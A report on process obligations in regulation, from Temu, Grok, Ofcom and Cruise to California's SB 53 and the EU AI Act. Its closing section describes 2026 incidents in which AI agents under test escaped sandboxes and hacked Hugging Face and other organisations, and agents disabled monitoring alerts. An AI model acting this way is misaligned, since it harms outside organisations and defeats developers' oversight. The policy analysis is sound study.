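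### Temu's inadequate risk assessment

Temu, an online marketplace with about 75 million monthly users in the EU, submitted a risk assessment in 2024. The Commission opened proceedings that October, and on 28 May 2026 it fined Temu €200 million because the assessment was inadequate.

The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes three faults. Temu relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own site, seriously underestimated how often customers would come across illegal products, and failed to examine properly how its recommendations and promotions by influencers could spread those products.

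The Commission had to measure the risk to show that Temu had underestimated it. An independent testing organisation bought products from Temu for the Commission. A very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many of the baby toys contained excessive levels of chemicals or had parts that could come off and choke a child. The Commission also used data from customs and product-safety authorities.

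The data protection authority overseeing the pharmacy would have faced the same difficulty with a thin data protection impact assessment. The Commission took almost 19 months from opening proceedings to fining Temu. The charge was still narrower than one about Temu's safeguards would have been, because the Commission did not have to show what Temu should have done to keep dangerous chargers off the site.

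The second charge followed on 17 November 2026, when the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act* reported ineffective product checks, weak moderation and an ineffective system of sanctions. Unlike Capone's prosecutors, the Commission is still pursuing the harder charge after succeeding with the easier one. The November finding is provisional, and Temu can contest it.

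Temu called the fine disproportionate and objected that it concerned the company's first assessment, which did not reflect its current systems, according to Politis' *EU Fines Temu €200 Million Over Dangerous Products and Failed Safety Checks* (2026). The objection has some merit, since companies and regulators were both new to the exercise in 2024. But exempting first assessments would give platforms little reason to take them seriously, and consumers were buying the chargers in the meantime.

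The decision also put Temu under continuing supervision. In October 2026 the Commission accepted Temu's plan to correct the breach. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) lists five measures, including a risk analysis based on Temu's own platform, reliable metrics and a study of how sellers manipulate its features. Temu has four months to produce an interim assessment covering the six months to 30 November. The Commission should learn more about the danger from these measures, but they mostly concern analysis. The second case will determine whether Temu has to improve its product checks.

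Jahangir (2026), in *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine*, notes that other cases, including Meta's, similarly focus on how platforms construct and justify their assessments.

### X and the missing assessment of Grok

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, including children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate of 23,000 or more child sexual abuse images, which the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated from a sample.

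In early January 2026 the European Commission told X to keep all documents about Grok until the end of the year. On 26 January it opened a formal investigation. According to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), it is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of Grok, and whether X sent the Commission a separate risk assessment before adding Grok's features to the platform. The Commission had earlier asked the second question about TikTok Lite.

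By then, X had published three annual risk reports. Vergnolle found that none of them mentioned Grok as a risk, although X had built it into the platform. In one report, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" and concluded that it had the risk under control. Vergnolle considered whether X could lawfully have treated Grok as a separate service, and concluded that X had to assess it, either as part of the platform or as a related system.

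Platforms send these reports to the Commission, so its staff could have noticed before the scandal that Grok was missing from them. But they opened the formal case afterwards. Even in a document that firms must submit every year by law, a gap may attract little attention until somebody is harmed.

The Grok case was still undecided when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December 2026, more than ten months after it opened. The Commission's list of enforcement steps, updated on 6 November, shows no interim measures or preliminary findings in the case. This makes it harder to argue that the missing document led to the quick result against TikTok. One difference is that X restricted Grok's editing of images of real people in mid-January, which made an emergency order harder to justify. X also had much more reason to defend its main AI product than TikTok had to defend a trial of gift vouchers.

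Politics may have slowed the Commission too. *Waiting for the DSA's Big Enforcement Moment*, written before the first DSA fine, attributed slow enforcement partly to tensions with the United States. The Commission later fined X €120 million, in December 2025, for misleading blue check marks and for restricting access to advertising information and researchers' access to data. In September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X's court challenge to the fine (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

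A platform that records a risk can also face enforcement. On 3 December 2026 the Commission provisionally found that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from fraudulent advertisements. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) cites Meta's first four annual reports, which identified the risk and showed it largely unchanged. As in the Snap case, this may encourage companies to record less. In the Grok investigation, however, X could be fined up to 6% of turnover for leaving Grok out, so omitting a risk may be no safer.

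### Ofcom and websites outside the UK

The Commission usually deals with large companies that have offices and income in the EU. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023 against many smaller websites as well, including some with no presence in the country.

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires sites where users can post or search for material to assess the risk of illegal content. Sites that children are likely to use must also assess the risks to children. Providers must keep written records of these assessments and of the safety measures they have taken, and Ofcom can demand the records through an information notice. The first assessments of illegal content were due by 16 March 2025. The maximum fine, including for failing to answer Ofcom's questions, is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

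In April 2025 Ofcom asked 4chan, a US message board whose users post anonymously, for its illegal-content risk assessment. It later asked for the company's worldwide revenue, which it would need to calculate a fine. 4chan answered neither request. On 13 October Ofcom fined it £20,000 and added £100 a day for up to 60 days, so 4chan could owe at most £26,000 for this failure.

The fine did not make 4chan cooperate, and its lawyers said it would not pay. In August, 4chan and Kiwi Farms, another message board, had already sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington, D.C., arguing that the UK had no authority over American companies with no operations there and that the demands violated the US Constitution's protection of free speech. A larger fine would have met the same objection, and the amount hardly matters until a court that 4chan has to obey enforces the penalty.

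Itai Tech, by contrast, blocked UK visitors from its "nudification" site, which used AI to create fake nude images, after Ofcom began to investigate. Months later, in November 2025, Ofcom fined the company £50,000 for having no effective age checks and £5,000 for failing to answer an information request. The smaller process fine therefore cannot explain the block. The site also remained available in other countries, and people in the UK could still reach it by disguising their location.

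In serious cases, Ofcom can go further and ask a court to order payment companies and advertisers to stop dealing with a site, or internet providers to block it. These orders apply to businesses within the court's reach, so they don't require the site's cooperation. But they are a drastic response to a missing document, particularly when most of the site's content is lawful speech. Ofcom would have a better case for blocking a site if it could also show that illegal material was harming people. The Commission similarly combined the missing TikTok Lite assessment with a claim about mental health.

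### Cruise and the crash report of October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of the carmaker General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. At about 9.30pm on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath it at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

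The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, had ordered companies in 2021 to report crashes involving automated driving systems. They had to report a serious crash within a day and send an update after ten days, including a description of what happened after the impact. Cruise's first report described the impact but left out the dragging, although staff had seen it on video by the next morning. The ten-day update also left it out.

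Cruise also met NHTSA and California officials on 3 October. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that employees had tried to show the officials the full video and let it "speak for itself", without mentioning the dragging, and that connection problems interrupted some of the showings. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive them. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said it had seen only the part of the video before the car moved again, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency.

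| Authority | Basis | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV, October 2023 | Unsafe vehicles and misrepresented safety information | Suspension of driverless permits |
| California Public Utilities Commission, June 2024 | Withholding information about the crash | $112,500 |
| NHTSA, September 2024 | Incomplete crash reports | $1.5 million and at least two years of extra reporting |
| Department of Justice, November 2024 | False report intended to influence a federal investigation | $500,000 |

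The omission led to a federal civil penalty and a federal criminal charge. NHTSA imposed the civil penalty for a breach of the reporting duty, so it did not depend on why Cruise had left out the dragging. The criminal charge was for falsifying a record to influence NHTSA's investigation, an offence that requires intent. Cruise admitted the offence, and prosecutors agreed to drop the charge after three years if the company kept to the terms of their agreement. Neither authority had to prove that the car's software was defective or that Cruise had caused the woman's injuries.

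The three fines came to about $2.1 million. NHTSA could have sought more than $130 million for a related series of violations, so its $1.5 million fine was about 1% of the maximum. Cruise reportedly settled the injured woman's claim for several million dollars, more than the three fines combined.

The permit suspension hurt Cruise much more than the fines. The DMV imposed it on 24 October 2023, three weeks after the crash, and Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country two days later. Its chief executive resigned in November. In December it dismissed nine senior managers and cut about a quarter of its staff. A year later GM stopped funding the taxi business, in which it had invested more than $10 billion, and said this would save over $1 billion a year, so one day's savings would exceed the three fines combined.

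The misleading report was only partly responsible for the loss. The DMV suspended the permits partly because it considered the cars unsafe, and it had told Cruise to halve its San Francisco fleet in August, after a collision with a fire engine. GM also cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the taxi business. An honest report might still have led to a suspension, because the car had dragged a woman along the street. But the DMV would have had one fewer reason to act, and Cruise could have asked for its permits back without first explaining why it had misled the agency.

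A licensing authority is better placed to enforce these obligations than one that can only impose fines. A company that needs a permit to operate has to keep the authority's trust, so even a small omission can put the permit at risk. 4chan, which needed no permit from Ofcom, could ignore the regulator.

### Tesla's late crash reports

In June 2025 NHTSA relaxed its reporting order. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, and they no longer have to report some minor ones. The extra time should make first reports more complete, though it would not have helped at Cruise, where staff knew about the dragging before they filed.

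Two months later NHTSA opened an audit into why Tesla had submitted many crash reports several months late. Tesla said a fault in its data collection had caused the delays and that it had fixed the fault. NHTSA set out to check the cause, look for missing reports and see whether the fix worked. The agency did not allege that Tesla had hidden the facts of any particular crash.

The Tesla audit is closer to stand-alone enforcement than the Cruise case. NHTSA discovered Cruise's omission because a widely reported crash led several agencies to compare what the company had told them. Late reports are easier to find because each one gives the date of the crash and the agency knows when it received the report. Comparing those dates doesn't reveal omissions, and finding them requires a second source, such as the car's own video.

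## How frontier AI safety frameworks became legal duties, 2023 to 2026

Frontier AI developers wrote safety frameworks before any law required them to. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that same month, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks. In most frameworks, the developer lists dangerous capabilities, tests its models for them and promises stronger safeguards for any model that reaches a stated threshold.

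No authority had a specific power to penalise a developer that broke these promises. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have imposed a substantive obligation on developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, which consists mostly of process obligations and took effect on 1 January 2026. In the findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature described frameworks as an industry best practice but found that some developers were not reporting enough to protect the public.

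### Publishing a framework and following it

SB 53 applies to developers that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties cover only "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers must still report incidents and publish basic facts about their models, but the section on civil penalties mentions only large ones.

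The duties concern "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight to commit a cyberattack or something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

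A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing these risks. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer sets and tests capability thresholds, what safeguards it applies as a result, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The Act doesn't set the thresholds or specify which safeguards are good enough.

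SB 53 is management-based regulation that gives firms unusual discretion. Unlike the rules for meat plants, it adds no substantive duty to keep the product safe. A developer could lawfully promise very little, although whatever it promises becomes binding.

Suppose a developer commits in its safety framework to having two outside groups test every model before release, then releases a model that only one group has tested. California's attorney general can bring a case against the developer without showing that the second group would have found anything. If the developer had committed to "appropriate" outside testing, the attorney general would first have to argue about what was appropriate.

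Developers can also change their promises, but they must review the framework at least once a year and publish any materially changed version, with their reasons, within 30 days of the change. An investigator therefore has to establish which version applied on the day in question. The Act does not expressly require developers to keep old versions, or the test results and minutes that would show whether they followed the framework. Its only retention rule concerns redactions. A developer may redact parts of a published document to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

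### Reports on new models and on internal use

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every report must include basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarise the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else it did to follow the framework. It can put this information in a system card, the technical document that developers usually publish with a model.

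Investigators can compare this report's date with the model's release date, as the UK data protection authority did with the risk assessment for Snapchat's chatbot and the Italian authority did with the one for ChatGPT. The report also commits the developer to an account of its testing before anyone knows whether the model will cause harm.

The transparency report is due only when a developer makes a model available to others. Developers also use their most capable models internally, sometimes for months, so SB 53 has a separate rule for internal use. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The public cannot obtain these summaries under the state's public records law.

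The words "any assessment" may leave a gap, because a developer whose framework commits it to few assessments will have little to summarise. The framework must describe how the developer assesses the risks of internal use, so a developer that skips a promised assessment violates its framework.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The first report needs only the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use.

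The Act lists four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury
- harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- there is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury"
- a model uses "deceptive techniques" to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

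Two of these require somebody to be hurt, and another requires harm from a catastrophic risk. The last requires deception but no injury, and the developer must first make a judgement about risk.

The list therefore omits some serious events. If a foreign intelligence service copies the weights of the world's most capable model and nobody is hurt, the developer has no clear duty to report the theft. If a terrorist uses a model's advice to kill ten people with a chemical weapon, the developer can argue that no catastrophic risk materialised, because the definition requires more than 50 deaths or injuries.

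In a third example, a model in internal use reaches the internet through a connection its developer forgot to close, breaks into a hospital's computers and copies patient records. If no patient is hurt and the model did not deceive its developer, the developer probably does not have to report the break-in. The break-in would be an obvious near miss, the kind of incident OSHA requires chemical plants to examine in their hazard analyses.

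SB 53's whistleblower provisions contain a second, slightly wider definition of a critical safety incident, which also covers unauthorised access to model weights that leads to property damage. This definition helps determine which employees the law protects, but it does not extend what developers must report.

The deadline also runs only from discovery, so a developer with poor monitoring may never trigger it. Ireland's data protection authority addressed a similar problem in the Twitter case by asking when the company should have known of the breach, but SB 53 refers only to "discovering" an incident. SB 53 allows but does not require a developer to amend its first report when it learns more, whereas Cruise had to send the US road-safety regulator an update after ten days.

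### Whistleblowers and public statements

A regulator that receives only short summaries will often depend on employees to find out what the summaries omit. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable colleague, and may not use a contract to prevent such reports. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger or breach exists.

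Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give the person who raised a concern monthly updates on the investigation, and share reports and responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with those accused in a report. These rules create dated records of who in management learned of a problem and when. In the case against Massey Energy's chief executive, prosecutors had to piece that information together from other documents.

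An employee who suffers retaliation for a disclosure can sue under SB 53. Once the employee shows that the disclosure probably contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. No other provision of SB 53 expressly shifts the burden of proof.

SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it, and prohibits large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. These are substantive obligations, but they make the process duties more useful because an investigator can compare a system card with the test results behind it. The SEC had to challenge SolarWinds's Security Statement as securities fraud, which involves investors and a guilty state of mind. California's attorney general does not have to prove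 either, although the prohibition does not cover statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

### A maximum of $1 million per violation

A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a prohibited statement or breaks its own framework.

The sum is small for such companies. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The total could rise if a court counted each model or each missed test as a separate violation, as OSHA began doing with missing injury records in 1986. SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations or whether a breach continues until the developer corrects it, and the latter question decided the AKM case.

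Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and the Act gives that office no new power to demand documents, so investigators have to use general powers such as subpoenas. Private groups have to rely on other laws. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court in November 2026 for an injunction against five frontier developers.

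### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 largely copy the California law. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, describes the main differences in a guide it updated in July 2026. From 1 January 2027, both states will require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, instead of California's 15 days. New York also requires more detailed frameworks.

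Illinois adds an annual audit by an independent firm from 1 January 2028, when its framework duty also begins. The auditor checks whether the developer published its framework, followed it and issued the required reports, but not whether the models are safe. The developer must give the auditor the materials it reasonably needs, publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, and keep the full report for as long as the model is in use plus five years. The attorney general can ask to see the full report.

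The audit required by one of the three state laws is their clearest provision for routine checking. Under the other two laws, officials may have little reason to compare a framework with a developer's conduct until something goes wrong. An auditor who visits every year will find a skipped test sooner. However, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The law bars payment that depends on the findings, but the auditor still has an interest in being hired again.

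Illinois will also bar a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This requirement resembles a licence, but the penalty for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, a much weaker threat than the permit suspension Cruise faced.

### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's rules cover more models and include substantive duties. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the California threshold. The European Commission's AI Office can also add or exempt models. The provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, keep it secure, and document and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025.

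The Code of Practice explains how a provider can meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. Meta declined, so it must show by other adequate means that it complies. A signatory must give the AI Office its framework and, before putting a model on the EU market, a report on that model. The report must describe the model, its tests and its safeguards, and explain why the remaining risks are acceptable. SB 53 requires a summary of what the developer did but not this justification.

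As METR notes, the Code recommends giving outside evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before release. Signatories should normally engage evaluators for each new model, and at least every six months for their most capable ones.

The Code also defines serious incidents more broadly than SB 53. The table applies both sets of rules to some hypothetical events.

| Event | Deadline under SB 53 | Deadline under the EU Code |
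|---|---|---|
| A developer loses control of a model and a person dies | 15 days | 10 days |
| A thief copies a model's weights and nobody is hurt | No clear duty to report | 5 days |
| A model shuts down a power grid, with $200 million of damage and no injuries | Probably no duty to report | 2 days |
| A model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring, without causing harm | 15 days, if catastrophic risk has materially increased | None, unless it also breaches security seriously |

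After the first report, a signatory must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must describe the chain of events and the root cause, and the signatory must keep the documentation for at least five years. An investigator two years later should therefore be able to compare the dated reports and check whether the developer's account changed.

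The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information from a provider. If these are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model and require access to it, including its source code. It can also require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

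The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the developer with $20 billion in revenue, that is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. The same ceiling applies to breaching a main duty, giving misleading information, ignoring a demand for documents and refusing access to the model. Developers therefore have less reason to withhold a damaging document under the AI Act than platforms might have under the Digital Services Act, where the maximum fine for a misleading answer is only a sixth of the maximum for the underlying breach. The Commission must show intent or negligence, as regulators must for GDPR fines.

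The Commission fines providers for breaking the Act, and the Code is only one way of complying with it. To fine a signatory for breaking a promise in its framework, the Commission has to connect that promise to one of the Act's duties. In California, breaking the framework is itself a violation.

### The duties and the five uses

The table compares the main duties with the five uses of a process obligation. The last column marks those that officials can check without proving that anyone was harmed.

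| Duty | Separate charge | Evidence | Burden of proof | Penalty | Access or supervision | Checkable without harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: publish a framework | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| SB 53: follow the framework | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes, if the promise is specific |
| SB 53: report on each new model | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| SB 53: summarise risks of internal use | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
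| SB 53: report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Only for deception by a model |
| SB 53: protect whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| SB 53: make no misleading statements | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes, but falsity may be hard to prove |
| Illinois: arrange a yearly audit | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| EU Code: give the AI Office a framework and model reports | Indirectly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
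| EU: report serious incidents | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Only for some security breaches |
| EU: answer demands and allow evaluations | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |

SB 53's duty to report incidents is less useful for enforcement than the GDPR's duty to report breaches. The attorney general must usually first show that a person was hurt and that a loss of control or a theft of model weights caused the injury, which involves much of the same difficulty as proving the substantive case. The duties to publish a framework and report on new models depend on release dates, so they work better as separate charges.

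In California, the only factor SB 53 lists for setting a penalty is the severity of the violation. It offers no express reduction for a developer with a thorough framework, which at least avoids the problem Krawiec describes, where firms earn credit for procedures that change nothing. The Commission, by contrast, must consider a provider's commitments under the Code when it sets a fine.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

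The first public attempt to hold a developer to its framework under SB 53 came five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) described it as the first model OpenAI had treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. A High model removes existing obstacles to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cybersecurity tests.

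The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The group said OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity risk but appeared to have released it without the special safeguards the framework required at that level. Those safeguards were meant to stop models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities.

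OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. In a system card note, it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cybersecurity capability occurred together with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this autonomy in proxy tests, and that its internal experts agreed. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this autonomy.

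The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, added that OpenAI had rated the model High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, so by the same logic it should have assumed High autonomy too.

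This objection seems strong, but a court would first have to decide what the framework meant. OpenAI conceded in its note that readers could take the old wording to require the safeguards regardless of the model's autonomy. OpenAI may have complied if the note only explained the old rule, but if the note changed the rule, OpenAI had to follow the old version until the change took effect. The UK's data protection authority had accepted a similar explanation from Snap.

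The complaint did not require proof of harm, since nobody alleged that GPT-5.3-Codex had hurt anyone. It was still not easy to prove, because the promise depended on a contested phrase and on an ability that OpenAI could not measure properly.

No public enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex is known to have followed. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. The Midas Project could not itself sue for the penalty.

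In September the group made a simpler accusation, that OpenAI had not published risk tiers it had promised. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the company made the promise in a new Frontier Governance Framework, which it published in May to meet the law's requirements. Every new model would get a tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a tier in any category.

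Showing that a tier is missing is much easier than settling what an ambiguous clause means. OpenAI broke its framework if it never assigned the tiers, and if it assigned them privately, it arguably broke SB 53's requirement to summarise the results in its transparency reports. OpenAI again said it was confident it complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and said the new document explained how its practices matched particular regulations. But the Midas Project pointed out that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control.

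If the accusation is right, the maximum penalty depends on what a court counts as a violation. It would be $3 million for three releases, or $12 million if the four missing tiers in each release count separately. Mowshowitz had argued in February that he would not delay a release by even a day to avoid a fine of a few million dollars.

He also thought that SB 53 punished OpenAI for making good commitments and for being honest about not having met them. A developer that had promised no special safeguards for High models would have faced no complaint in February. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, stressed that the law requires little, since a company can choose its own plan and change it, as long as it follows the current version and tells the truth about it. Both points are fair, and together they suggest that a careful lawyer would advise a developer to promise less, which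 would make the framework less useful to investigators and perhaps the models less safe.

### Proposals to go further

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report on the three state laws, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. By the time it appeared in October, California was already considering stricter rules. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state in August to strengthen it after the company's models escaped a test environment and hacked another company.

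On 18 November California published recommendations from its Government Operations Agency, which had consulted four outside experts. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the main ones. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing during training, development and deployment, and widen incident reporting. It could also order a company to shut down a model in an emergency, and could limit the use of AI to design its own successors. The legislature would have to turn these proposals into law.

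State standards would address the incentive Mowshowitz described, because a developer could no longer reduce its legal risk below the common minimum by promising less. Prosecutors could also compare a developer's conduct with a rule the state had written, instead of arguing over what the developer had meant. The state would need enough expertise to write good rules and keep them current, and legislators relied on developers' own frameworks because this was difficult. Wider incident reporting would be simpler to adopt. If developers had to report stolen weights and escapes that injured nobody, officials could charge a developer with failing to report without first proving an injury.

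Members of Congress had also proposed frontier AI bills by early December, but none had become law. SB 53 does not apply wherever federal law preempts it, and the Office of Emergency Services can let developers meet their incident-reporting duties by following a federal standard that is at least as strict.

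## Investigations after AI agents hacked outside organisations, July to December 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform where people share AI models and datasets. That summer, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. The incidents gave authorities their first real chance to use the new frontier AI laws after a harm. By early December, US authorities had mostly used older, more general laws, while the European Commission had begun to use the AI Act.

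### Who noticed, and when

The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks with little human direction. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, reported it to the FBI and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI had not noticed that its agents were attacking another company, and says it found out only after Hugging Face told it.

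*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed its part in the hack on 21 July. The day before, OpenAI had announced a separate incident in which another unreleased model left its test environment, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

The known damage was limited. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test and had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). No injuries were reported.

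### Why SB 53 did not require a report

The state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The attack caused no reported injuries, and access to five datasets is far below the Act's thresholds for catastrophic risk, so three of the four kinds of critical safety incident did not apply.

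The fourth kind is a model using deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such deception. KQED reports that the Act expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

That reading may be too broad. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, but as KQED points out, nobody had told them to break into another company. A lawyer could argue that a test of hacking is not a test designed to make a model deceive its developer. Even then, the state would have to show that the models had deceived OpenAI and that this materially increased catastrophic risk.

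A later disclosure fits the fourth kind better. In early October, according to Boone, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The agents were in ordinary use, so the exclusion for tests would probably not apply. Whether OpenAI had to report this would depend on how much it increased catastrophic risk, which OpenAI is the first to judge. Any report would have gone to the Office of Emergency Services, not to the public.

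KQED also notes that California requires a hacked company to disclose a data breach, but that no comparable law requires a developer to publicly disclose that its model did the hacking.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still thought the law was strong but did not consider the work finished. By September, according to Pho, he was saying that Governor Newsom should have signed SB 1047, the earlier bill that would have imposed a duty of reasonable care.

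### The letter of 3 August

On 3 August, 15 state attorneys general, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They argued that OpenAI may have broken state and federal law, "including consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes" (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They did not rely on any law about frontier AI. The three states with such laws, California, New York and Illinois, were not among the 15.

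The letter is mainly a demand that OpenAI preserve eleven categories of material. SB 53 would have required OpenAI to create some of this material, but not most of it.

| Material to preserve | Nearest duty under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| The July intrusion, including other accounts or services used in it | None, as the incident was not reportable |
| How OpenAI discovered the intrusion | None, as the incident was not reportable |
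| The unreleased model involved | Transparency report, once the model is released |
| Internal reviews and public statements about the intrusion | No duty to keep them |
| Cases in which models used login details exposed online | None |
| Tests that prompt models to attempt advanced hacking | Framework must describe how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities |
| Earlier intrusions by any OpenAI model or agent | Incident report, if the intrusion was critical |
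| Notes that agents apparently left for future versions of themselves | None |
| Policies, procedures and oversight for safe testing | Framework |
| Concerns, complaints and recommendations about safeguards | Anonymous reporting channel |
| Staff who were involved or knew about any of this | None |

The categories cover what OpenAI did and what it knew beforehand. Press reports had described warning signs before July, including tests run with monitoring systems disconnected. If staff had complained about those tests, their emails could show that managers knew of the danger, much as the daily violation reports did in the Blankenship case.

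The attorneys general warned that failing to preserve the material could lead to "spoliation sanctions" if they went to court. Spoliation is the loss or destruction of evidence, and a court can respond by fining the party responsible or inferring that the evidence was unfavourable to it. The threat rests on general litigation law, under which US courts usually expect a company to keep evidence once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit, so OpenAI's duty may have begun before the letter arrived.

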